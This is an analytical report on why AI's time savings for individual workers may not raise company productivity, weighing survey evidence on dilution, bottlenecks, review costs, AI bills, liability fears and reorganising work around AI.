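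But tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to look for, and they don't show whether customers want the new feature. An agent that misunderstands a task may also build the same misunderstanding into its tests, and its code will pass them.

Pralong, the McKinsey senior partner, explains software's head start differently. He argues that coding and contact centres mislead chief executives because both had organised their work long before today's AI. Contact centres had spent decades sorting calls into queues and recording the outcomes. Software teams had tests, code review and continuous integration, which automatically checks every change as developers add it. AI could speed up a system that already worked, whereas many other departments have never agreed on what a good result is or how to recognise one.

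Some evidence supports him. DeBellis and colleagues call AI an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of well-run software organisations and the problems of badly run ones, as one would expect if a company has to be orderly before it can benefit from AI. In McKinsey's main AI survey, some departments, such as supply chains and manufacturing, outdid software engineering on cost savings. These departments tend to have repeatable steps and results that are easy to count.

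But good organisation is not enough for AI to speed up work. Mature open-source projects usually have tests, code review and public lists of tasks, but METR's developers were slower with AI in early 2025. Those who returned for the second trial were probably faster with AI, but their projects had been well organised all along, so better tools more likely explain the change. Alibaba's customer-service operation is also highly organised, and its assistant shortened chats by only about 1 percent.

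Pralong also concedes more success to software than the evidence requires. His example is the 26 percent increase in completed tasks, which he himself says doesn't show that a company will earn more. Many software teams have had tests and code review for years and have still gained little from AI. If their trouble is that people can't review code as fast as agents write it, the orderly process that Pralong credits for software's head start may now be holding them back.

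## Why might workers' gains fail to reach the company?

Workers can save time with AI without making their company much more productive. Most employees use AI rarely or not at all, so even large savings for individual users amount to only a percent or two of the company's total working hours. Some of that time is then lost while work waits for approval or a colleague corrects an AI draft.

### A few hours spread over the whole payroll

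A company's gain is roughly the share of staff who use AI, times the share of their hours it saves, times the share of those saved hours that they turn into output. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week. If 300 of them use AI to save 3 hours each, they save 7.5 percent of their own time, but the company saves only 900 of its 40,000 paid hours, or 2.25 percent. If staff turn half of the saved time into output, the company produces about 1.1 percent more.

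That company is close to the American average. In August 2026, 32 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a random sample. Gallup's wider figure of 53 percent includes people who use AI only a few times a year, who can't be saving much time in an average week. Frequent use was also most common among leaders, at 51 percent, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. It was 26 percent among employees who manage nobody, and they far outnumber leaders.

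Surveys of businesses give a different figure because they count businesses rather than people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Census Bureau's latest figure, which is that 25.0 percent of American establishments use AI. Between December and May the share was 17 to 20 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A business counts as a user if even one person there uses AI in any of its functions.

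Large businesses are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates from the same survey that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found last winter that 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Only about a tenth of businesses answered Bonney and colleagues' questions, so none of these shares is exact.

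The Census Bureau also surveys workers, and their answers allow a better estimate of the total. In March 2026, 55 percent of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70 percent of those had used it in the past week, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The Bureau asked these recent users how many more hours their work would have taken without AI.

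| Time saved in the past week | Share of that week's users |
|---|---|
| AI took extra time | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than an hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

If people in each band saved its midpoint amount, and those in the top band averaged six hours, the average user saved about two hours. That week, 38.5 percent of all workers used AI, so the saving averages about 46 minutes per worker, or 1.9 percent of a 40-hour week.

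The saving per user may not have grown much lately. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes a November 2024 survey that asked workers a similar question. Users saved 5.4 percent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, but the saving across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4 percent. If the two surveys are comparable, nearly all the growth in the saving across all workers since then has come from more people using AI. Recent users may save less than early users, though, and the average per user would then hide rising gains among the early users.

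The time savings are also concentrated among a few workers. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. Nine percent said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The researchers recruited respondents online, not at random, so the true shares could differ somewhat.

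Lazer and colleagues also found that 74 percent of workers in information and technology said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26 percent in health care and 20 percent in hospitality. Even if each user saves the same amount of time, a hospital's average gain per worker is therefore much smaller than a software company's. That may be the simplest reason for Kutcher's exception.

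Dilution can't be the whole explanation if office workers save as much time as some surveys suggest. *AI at Work* (June 2026), a survey of 11,749 people by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group, found that 74 percent of office employees who manage nobody use AI regularly, and that 42 percent of these regular users save at least eight hours a week. So 31 percent of all these non-managers save a full day or more, which is at least 6 percent of the whole group's hours even if nobody else saves any time. OpenAI's own survey of 9,000 workers at 100 organisations found savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI Says AI Is Saving Workers an Hour a Day* (2025).

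A company would struggle to miss a saving that large, so either most of the saved time is wasted or people overestimate how much they save. Overestimation probably explains much of this. The Copilot trial's software logs showed a saving of 1.3 hours a week on email and little elsewhere, and the developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

If dilution matters, companies that use AI in more of their work should do better. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions and for more tasks reported better commercial performance. But successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, so the link doesn't prove that wider use caused their success.

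### Faster steps and slow approvals

Suppose one step takes 30 percent of a project's time, and AI makes that step twice as fast. The whole project then takes 15 percent less time. Even if AI did the step instantly, the project would take only 30 percent less time.

The value of this depends on who does the other steps. Someone who does the whole project alone can finish nearly 18 percent more projects a year, because each takes 15 percent less time. When different groups do the steps, the company can finish projects only as fast as the slowest group does its step.

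A bank like the one in Pralong's example might have analysts who prepare 50 loan applications a week and a credit committee with time to decide on 40. If AI lets the analysts prepare 100, the committee still decides on 40, and the bank makes no more loans. The analysts are twice as productive, but the main result is a longer queue. To gain anything, the bank has to speed up the committee's work or give the analysts something else to do.

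The evidence for this outside software is mostly indirect. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a Gallup article, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate. That fits the Copilot trial, where email took less time but meetings took as long as before. It would also explain why software teams that write code much faster often deliver little more. Brian Elliott, an executive in residence at the workplace consultancy Charter, told Peck that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

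Gallup concludes that AI mostly speeds up existing work, but its survey comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to. Among employees whose organisations have adopted AI, 65 percent say it has had a positive effect on their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done in their organisation. Because the 65 percent includes people who saw a mild benefit, it is fairer to compare the 14 percent with the 17 percent who called the effect on their productivity "extremely positive", a gap of only three percentage points.

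Bottlenecks should matter less where one person handles a piece of work from start to finish, as in customer support, where faster agents did resolve more problems per hour. Even there, the company could still hit a limit if it had no more customers to help. A manager can check whether a bottleneck is holding back the gains by looking for where unfinished work piles up. If it isn't piling up anywhere, a bottleneck is probably not the explanation at that company.

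### What people do with the time they save

An employee who finishes a report on Thursday instead of Friday can take things easy, spend Friday improving the slides, or ask her manager for another report. Asking for another report would usually add most to the company's output, but it's the least attractive choice for her if working quickly just earns her more work. She may also worry about her job. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. If she has read about these layoffs, she has a good reason not to tell her manager that AI now does a fifth of her work.

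It is hard to know how many workers hide the time they save with AI, since they may hide it from a survey too. There is better evidence that some employers try to get more work out of that time. Among workers who told Lazer and colleagues that almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more from them since the technology arrived, compared with 25 percent where only a few people use it. Part of this gap may arise because demanding employers are more likely to push everyone to use AI. Higher expectations could turn saved time into output, but they also give workers a reason to hide it.

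Boston Consulting Group thinks companies waste much of the time AI saves because they give employees too little guidance on how to use it. In its June survey, 66 percent of regular AI users who don't manage anyone said their organisation gave them limited or no guidance on using the time they saved. Fifty-eight percent said they did not put it into more strategic work, compared with 36 percent of leaders. BCG concludes that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless companies track and deliberately reinvest it. *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that David Martin, who leads the firm's work on people and organisation, blames senior executives who struggle to explain what they want from AI.

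The 58 percent is a poor measure of waste, though. A clerk who uses the saved time to process more invoices raises the company's output without doing strategic work, while a manager who spends it in strategy meetings may not raise output. BCG didn't measure what workers produced in the time they saved, and it sells the advice that it says these companies lack.

AI users don't generally seem to be taking the time off, either. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a finding by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes a day more than those who don't. If AI caused the difference, the longer hours could hurt productivity. Someone who goes from 8 hours a day to 9.5 has to produce nearly 19 percent more to keep output per hour the same. But busy people may be more likely to turn to AI, and the Danish records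 showed no effect of chatbots on paid hours. ActivTrak's finding is therefore stronger evidence against widespread idleness than evidence that AI makes people work longer.

Some executives argue that workers should keep part of the time AI saves. *Companies are cashing in on AI productivity gains* (Burleigh, 2026) reports on an October 2026 conference where Amanda Poole, the chief people officer of the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, asked how much the company should take and how much it should give back if AI brings a 20 percent productivity gain. The company has begun exploring a "well-being quotient" to split the gain, but Poole said it hadn't solved the problem.

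Splitting the saved time with employees would affect company-level productivity. Someone who works 20 percent faster can do 40 hours of work in about 33 hours and 20 minutes. If the company gives back half of the saved time as paid time off, the employee works 36 hours and 40 minutes and does what used to take 44 hours. Output rises by 20 percent per hour worked but only 10 percent per paid hour. In return, employees have a reason to be open about how much time AI saves them, and perhaps to stay at the company longer. Whether that is worth the other 10 percent probably depends on how much of the saved time they would otherwise hide.

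Other executives at the conference wanted to use the saved time in ways that are hard to measure. Maggie Hulce, chief revenue officer of the job site Indeed, said AI saves its employees six hours a week, which the company wants to spend on creative thinking and innovation. PepsiCo's Athina Kanioura warned against demanding a business case for every use of AI, because some benefits are hard to quantify. They may be right, but a company that follows this advice will also struggle to tell time spent on new ideas from wasted time.

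### Checking AI's work, and passing on its mistakes

Managers increasingly spend their time on work that AI has produced. In a survey published in October 2026 by Wharton Human-AI Research and the research firm GBK Collective, 72 percent of managers at large American companies said their focus had moved from creating work to managing what AI creates (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*). The share was 63 percent among managers and directors and 82 percent among vice presidents and above.

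That is a big change in what managers say they do, but it doesn't measure how much time they lose. Vice presidents have always spent much of their day reviewing other people's work, and checking an AI draft may take no longer than checking an analyst's. Also, 80 percent of these managers reported positive financial returns from AI, which would be odd if review had used up the whole gain, though only 28 percent called the returns strongly positive. The companies are large, and the previous year's survey covered firms with more than 1,000 employees, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025).

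Other surveys also found that checking AI's output takes time. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, 52 percent of respondents agreed that AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output, and 25 percent disagreed. The Work AI Institute found that AI saves its users about 11 hours a week but that they spend more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, according to the Miami Herald. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the study, says most people don't realise how much time they put into the tools to get the savings they claim. Glean, a company that sells AI, sponsors the institute.

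The six hours should be subtracted from the eleven only if people ignored their own checking when they estimated the eleven. In that case, the real saving is less than five hours. But the Census Bureau asked how many more hours people would have needed without AI, and anyone who answered carefully would already have allowed for checking, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

Even a careful estimate of the time AI saves an employee leaves out the time that colleagues lose. Suppose an employee saves an hour by having AI write a report and sends it to five people. If each of them spends an extra 15 minutes working out what it means, the company has lost 75 minutes to save 60. The employee can honestly say that AI saved an hour, and the five readers may never connect their lost time with AI. Some people call such documents "workslop".

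How often this happens is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from Glean's *Work AI Index*, the company's own account of the institute's research. It reports that employees are 52 percent less likely to pass on work they can't explain at organisations whose AI systems have good access to the context of people's work. So some people do pass on such work, but the comparison doesn't show how common it is or how much time recipients lose. The finding also favours Glean, whose sponsorship is reason enough to want independent confirmation.

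Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, points to less rework. People used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5 percent. The outputs may have been good enough to need few changes, or people may not have looked closely, in which case some of the mistakes went to their colleagues. Jeremy Korst, a Wharton lecturer who worked on the October survey, raises the second possibility, citing research on "cognitive surrender", in which reviewers approve AI's work without really checking it.

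The customer-support studies are reassuring because they measured what happened afterwards. If bad AI answers had created extra work later at Alibaba, more customers should have come back with the same problem, but on average they didn't. Marketing departments rarely record whether their work caused trouble for anyone else.

### Why AI bills rise while prices fall

In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 for every million tokens that the standard version of GPT-4 produced. Companies can now run models of about the same ability for a fraction of that price, yet they keep spending more on AI. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, explained why at an online session in September 2026 that Estrada covered. Companies now ask AI to do much more, and agents in particular reason at length, try things and revise their work before answering. AI vendors also keep some of the savings as higher profit margins.

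A hypothetical example shows how a company's AI bill can grow even as the price per token falls. At GPT-4's original price, a chatbot answer of 1,000 tokens would have cost 6 cents. If the price falls by 90 percent, to $6 per million tokens, but an agent uses 500,000 tokens to complete a task, the company pays $3 per request, 50 times as much as before. The agent may well do more than 50 times as much useful work, but someone has to check whether it does.

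Agents' costs are also unpredictable. Hämäläinen said the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another, because an agent can take different routes to the same result. He suggested comparing how long it takes to check an agent's work with how long a person would take to do the task. If a person needs an hour and checking takes six minutes, he said, an agent that succeeds more than 10 percent of the time could begin to create value.

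The 10 percent is the point at which checking and redoing failed work takes as long as doing everything by hand. If the agent succeeds one time in ten, a person checks its work for six minutes and then has a 90 percent chance of spending the full hour:

6 + (0.9 × 60) = 60

But this rule leaves out the cost of running the agent. If an employee costs $60 an hour, each dollar spent on the agent is worth a minute of the employee's work. A run that costs $1 raises the success rate needed from 10 to about 12 percent, and one that costs $30 raises it to 60 percent. The rule also assumes that the person checking spots every failure.

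McKinsey's next analysis, from October 14, suggests that companies' gains from AI depend heavily on its price. It estimated that cost-effective use of AI in selected tasks could be worth $2.52 trillion a year worldwide, after subtracting what companies would pay for AI and for people to review and redo its work. With AI costs 30 percent higher, the figure fell to $1.67 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). If the value is what remains after paying those costs, AI must cost at least $2.8 trillion a year for a 30 percent increase to remove $850 billion. Companies would then be spending more on AI than the $2.52 trillion they gained after costs.

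This model shows what could happen, not what companies have gained. It also leaves out the costs of training, infrastructure and organisational change, which would reduce the gain further. McKinsey included the 30 percent increase to test the model, not as a prediction.

Some AI bills have been very large. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in the first four months, and an Nvidia vice president said that computing for his team cost far more than its employees. Some of the spending may have bought very little. Rogelberg cites a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were "tokenmaxxing", or running up their AI use to meet the company's targets for it. At a private dinner for personnel executives that Peck attended, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought.

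These stories come mainly from large technology companies, and most companies spend far less on AI. The median AI budget in Baslandze and colleagues' survey of finance chiefs works out at very roughly $300 per employee. At that rate, the company with 1,000 employees would spend $300,000 a year. Its staff turn 450 saved hours a week into output, worth $900,000 over 50 weeks at $40 an hour, so the AI bill would equal a third of the gain. If its staff began using agents heavily and the bill tripled without any further gain in output, the bill would equal the whole gain.

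But the company's output per paid hour would still be 1.1 percent higher. AI bills can explain why a company has no extra profit, or no more output per dollar spent, but not why its workers produce no more per hour.

### Security and liability

Some companies have stopped AI projects because they fear what could go wrong. Banks worry about hackers, and about having to pay if a rogue agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that might have to pay for such a mistake are dropping the projects.

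Stopping can be sensible even if serious mistakes are rare. Suppose an agent that pays customers' bills saves a bank $2 per payment, but one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $50,000 in refunds and legal fees. The expected loss is $5 per payment, more than twice the saving. If only one payment in a million goes wrong, the expected loss falls to 5 cents and the agent saves the bank money. A bank that has never used such an agent has little way of knowing which error rate is closer to the truth, and it can't find out cheaply by trying.

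Uncertainty about who is responsible makes this harder. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, half the respondents who use AI regularly and have heard of agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI. Sonny Tambe, the Wharton professor who co-directs the group behind the October survey, says checking an agent's work gets more complicated when the work crosses departments. If a sales agent promises a discount that the finance department's agent then approves, each department can plausibly blame the other.

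Banks are cautious about AI, but Gallup found that 29 percent of employees in finance use it daily, more than in any other industry except technology. Banks seem willing to let people use AI to read and write, where an employee can catch a mistake, and more reluctant to let it act on a customer's account. If so, fear of liability holds back the uses that could change a bank's costs most. But that fear doesn't explain what happens to the time employees already save, since that time comes from uses banks already allow.

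### Which explanations have measurements behind them?

Dilution is the best-supported explanation. Gallup, the Census Bureau and the Northeastern researchers asked different people in different ways, and all found that regular users are a minority of workers. Bottlenecks have been measured in software, where tools record when each piece of work starts and finishes, but elsewhere the case for them depends mostly on arithmetic and on what people say about their meetings. Surveys also show that people spend time checking AI's work, but not how much of their colleagues' time they take up. The claim that employees waste the time they save comes largely from consultants. The evidence that liability fears stop projects is weaker still, because it consists mainly of executives' accounts, and Hornby's firm is getting more business from companies that don't know what to do with AI.

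Dilution leaves much of the gap unexplained. The Census answers imply that AI saves about 1.9 percent of Americans' working hours. That is more than six times the three-year productivity gain that American executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues, and about three times the 2025 gain implied by the finance chiefs' answers. Companies may be losing the difference to queues, slack and rework, or workers may be saving less time than they think. To find out, researchers would have to measure the time that individual employees save and trace its effect on what their company sells.

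## Do companies gain more when they reorganise work around AI?

Companies probably do gain more when they reorganise around AI, but nobody has shown this convincingly for the large, established companies that McKinsey advises. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in which startups that learned how other companies had reorganised around AI later earned nearly twice as much revenue as the rest. The evidence on older companies consists of interviews, surveys and a study of American factories, many of which became less productive when they adopted AI.

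Still, McKinsey and many economists believe that companies won't gain from AI until they redesign how they work. They base this largely on what happened with electricity and computers.

### Electricity and computers

American factories began switching from steam to electricity in the 1890s and gained little at first. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth across the building. Most manufacturers replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was.

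The larger gains from electric motors came after manufacturers redesigned their factories in the 1910s and 1920s, according to *The great reorg*, an essay by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital. Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could arrange them in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 paper that compared the electric motor with the computer.

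David was addressing a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had written, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and many economists concluded that companies had needed time to reorganise around their computers.

These precedents make AI look more promising than they should, because people choose them knowing that they turned out well and rarely write about technologies that companies reorganised around and later dropped. They are also a poor guide to how long AI will take. A manufacturer with a sound steam-powered factory had good reason to keep using it until it wore out, but a bank can change who approves a loan without replacing a building. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, companies should gain from AI sooner than they did from electricity.

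### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a formal theory of this pattern in 2021. They argued that a company's measured productivity can fall while it adapts to a new technology, because the work of adapting costs money but doesn't count as output.

Suppose a company's 100 workers together make 100 units a day. The company moves 10 of them to redesigning how it works, and recorded output falls to 90. It still pays 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. But the ten are building something valuable that the company's accounts leave out. If the redesign is worth as much as the units they would have made, the company is actually as productive as before. Suppose the redesign takes a year, after which all 100 workers together can make 115 units a day.

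| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making units | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers on the redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Units per day | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Units per paid worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

On a graph, the fall and the larger rise look roughly like a J. The company loses 10 units a day for a year and then gains 15 a day, so it makes up the loss in eight months. If the redesign took three years, making up the loss would take another two years. Measured productivity is also misleading during the rise. The increase from 90 to 115 looks like a gain of 28 percent, but part of it comes from ten people returning to their old jobs.

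The dip is sometimes a failure, although *The Productivity J-Curve*, You On AI's online guide to the theory, says "The dip is not failure." If the ten workers spend their year on a redesign that nobody uses, recorded output also falls to 90, and a shareholder can't tell from the accounts whether the redesign was useful.

The J-curve could explain some of the missing gains today, since even a little reorganising can hide a small gain. At the company with 1,000 employees whose use of AI adds 1.1 percent to output, 11 people working on a redesign would hide that gain. But a company can be in the J-curve's dip only if it is reorganising. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, only 21 percent of organisations had fundamentally redesigned any workflow when they introduced generative AI, according to AI Native Landscape's *78% Use AI, 80% See No Bottom-Line Impact*. That share has probably risen since.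 Companies that still haven't started reorganising have made no hidden investment that could produce gains later.

### What happened in American factories

The most detailed evidence of a J-curve with AI comes from manufacturing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey thousands of factories about their use of AI for *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. By 2021, about 23 percent used it in some form, for jobs such as forecasting sales or spotting faulty products on camera. These were predictive systems, not the language models that came later.

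Factories that used more AI were less productive. A factory that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use got 1.33 percent less output from the same inputs. That comparison may understate the loss if factories that were already more productive adopted AI sooner, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, the technique behind the European estimate of a 4 percent gain. With this method, the estimated loss was about 44 percent.

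The estimated 44 percent productivity loss applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills, and McElheran and colleagues say it isn't typical of digitally advanced businesses. Few factories could survive such a loss for long, so the estimate is better evidence that some factories lost productivity than of how much they lost.

Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger factories, those one standard deviation higher in AI use had about 2 percent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But this comparison leaves out factories that closed, which may have been the ones AI hurt most. The researchers also didn't know what year each factory adopted AI, so they couldn't follow individual factories through the dip and recovery, and instead inferred the J-shaped pattern from separate comparisons.

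In the example of the 100 workers, the company loses nothing of value during the dip, because the redesign is worth as much as the missing units. But the factories that used AI seem to have suffered real disruption. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues suggest that a company may also run a backup production line in case the AI fails, which ties up people and machines.

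Older factories lost the most, and dropping management practices that had worked well can explain about half of their loss. Those practices included regularly reviewing performance figures and investigating the causes of problems. At one car plant the researchers describe, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix a fault for everyone who might run into it. A factory that drops a habit like that when it installs a prediction system loses some of what its workers know. Some older factories apparently got rid of practices they needed, which is a reason to doubt that companies should reorganise as much as possible.

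"AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. Office AI is closer to that than factory AI, since a company can give its lawyers a chatbot without buying robots or stopping a production line. The productivity dip from generative AI may therefore be shallower.

Companies may make some of the adjustment more through practice than planning. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains from AI to what they call organisation capital, lasting knowledge about how to run a particular company that people learn on the job. They measured it from workers' job descriptions and found that the gains came from AI-skilled jobs that build this knowledge. If they are right, a company can't get all of the benefit just by redrawing its organisation chart.

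### An experiment with 515 startups

None of this shows what would have happened to the same companies if they had reorganised differently. A randomised experiment can, and *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports one with 515 fast-growing startups. All the startups received standard training in a three-month programme at the business school INSEAD, according to Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Hyunjin Kim, who led the study, said the aim was to get founders past obvious uses such as email and chatbots.

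The startups that received this information found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for labour didn't change, and they wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment. If their staffing and hours also stayed the same, their revenue per hour nearly doubled.

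The founders may have earned 90 percent more revenue from only 12 percent more tasks because they chose better things to work on, or because a few startups did extremely well. Kim and colleagues found that the revenue gains were largest in the top tenth, so the average is a poor guide to the typical startup's gain.

If 90 of 100 startups earn $10,000 each and the other 10 earn $100,000 each, their average revenue is $19,000. If the top ten then grow to $271,000 each and the other 90 gain nothing, the average rises to $36,100, or 1.9 times as much. The real gains may have been spread more widely, but a higher average should still be better news for an investor in all 100 startups than for the founder of one, who may not share in the gain.

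The experiment is still good evidence for the redesign view. The startups without the extra information also found uses for AI, so the difference came from knowing where else to use it. But the experiment didn't compare reorganising with better prompts or better access to AI, so it can't establish Nielsen's conclusion in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that profiting from AI is "not mainly a prompting or access problem". It also doesn't separate reorganising from using AI for more things, because the startups that heard about reorganising also used AI for more things.

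The results may not apply to an insurer with 20,000 employees. A startup's founders can quickly change how everyone works, and they have few old systems to replace. Many startups that join a programme called the AI Founder Sprint presumably make software, which Kutcher excluded from his claim.

### What Anthropic's customers describe

Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on November 23, 2026, comes closest to showing what happens inside older and larger companies. Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's Claude models, including manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

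At one construction company, project managers used to phone every building site each morning for a progress update and write a daily report for the client. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about more important matters, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). The company changed the managers' job as well as speeding up part of it. Whether the company became more productive depends on what the conversations with clients lead to, such as new contracts or fewer disputes. The article gives no figures for these results.

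Other companies combined jobs. Some had one person do the work of a product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that a project no longer had to pass from one to the next. Suppose each of the four needs a day, and the project waits two days at each of the three handoffs. It takes 10 days. If AI halves the time each person needs, the project still takes 8 days, because the waiting is unchanged. One person who does everything with AI avoids the waiting, and would finish in 4 days even if they were only half as fast as the specialists with AI.

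But those 4 days of paid work are as many as the company needed before AI, while four specialists with AI would have needed only 2. The customer gets the product much sooner, but the company's output per paid hour hasn't improved. Combining jobs raises productivity only if the generalist is nearly as quick as the specialists, or if customers will pay more for speed.

Some changes described in the interviews went badly. One company introduced a tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring by more than 90 percent. The reviewers didn't want twice the workload. Some finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards for faster work. An equipment maker used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, then dropped the idea because it had no support staff who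 spoke them.

A promising plan to reorganise work around AI can fail because the people who know the work don't want it to succeed. Companies often need their most experienced employees to write the prompts and check the results, and those employees can see that this might eliminate their jobs. One told Anthropic that helping would amount to building their own coffin. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* that leaders who push AI can also make workers feel watched. At some companies, supervisors begin the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and errors.

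Among the uses of AI whose benefits interviewees described, 55 percent increased the company's output and 19 percent cut costs. These percentages reflect the number of uses, not their financial value. The interviewees themselves judged both the value of AI and how much their company had reorganised. A manager who spent a year reorganising a department has a strong motive to think it was worthwhile, which could produce the reported link between value and reorganisation even if no real link existed.

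Anthropic was also interviewing its own customers. That leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up, and people may be polite about a product when its maker is asking. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. Anthropic would presumably prefer to sell a product that works without reorganising, which makes the main finding a little more believable, but it's also convenient for Anthropic if disappointed customers blame their own organisation.

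### McKinsey's findings on redesign

McKinsey's evidence covers many more companies, but it's weaker on cause and effect. Its July 2024 survey tested 25 features of organisations for a link with profit from generative AI, and workflow redesign had the strongest. A survey at a single point in time can't show that redesign is the biggest "driver" of profit, as AI Native Landscape calls it. A company that is already making money from AI may redesign more of its work because of that early success.

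The 2026 survey supports the same conclusion. McKinsey reports that high performers, the roughly 6 percent of respondents who credit AI with a sizeable share of profit, fundamentally redesign workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. They also pursue growth or innovation as well as efficiency, and their leaders are more committed to AI. Because these traits occur together, it's hard to tell which of them matters. A chief executive who cares about AI will probably fund the redesign, hire better engineers and report good results in a survey.

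McKinsey's Dan Tinkoff thinks companies are now more ready to redesign their work because employees have learned to use AI. That seems right, as about half of respondents said AI had helped them develop new skills. But the share of organisations reporting any profit from AI hasn't risen alongside those skills, as it should have by now if a lack of skills were the main obstacle. Either something else is holding companies back, as Tinkoff believes, or AI is worth less to them than he hopes.

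### Are companies that reorganise just better managed?

A company that manages to redesign its loan department probably has capable managers and money to spare, and might have done well without AI. This makes it hard to tell from McKinsey's surveys and Anthropic's interviews whether reorganising caused the gains. Research by Calvino and Fontanelli, cited in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), found that French firms that use AI are more productive largely because productive firms are more likely to adopt it. Firms that develop AI in-house were an exception. Building their own systems may have forced them to rethink how they work, but these firms are also unusual, which could itself explain the difference.

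*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that an American factory's earlier productivity didn't predict whether it used AI, but its size did, and factories with more structured management were more likely to use it. The productivity finding partly answers the objection, but a similar objection still applies to management.

The startup experiment provides better evidence because founders were picked at random to learn how other companies had reorganised, so good management can't explain the difference between the groups. Whether large companies gain more is still unknown, though a company could find out for itself. A bank with 200 branches could give them all the same AI tools, redesign loan approval at 100 branches picked at random, and compare sound loans per paid hour a year or two later. If the redesigned branches did no better, the bank could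 avoid the cost of redesigning the rest.

### Can the theory be wrong?

The redesign view can explain any result, because if a company reorganises and doesn't profit, a consultant can say it didn't reorganise enough. Supporters can make the view testable by deciding in advance what counts as a redesign and how long the gains should take. If companies that redesigned their work in 2025 were no more productive by 2028 than similar companies with the same tools, it would be hard to keep blaming a temporary dip in productivity.

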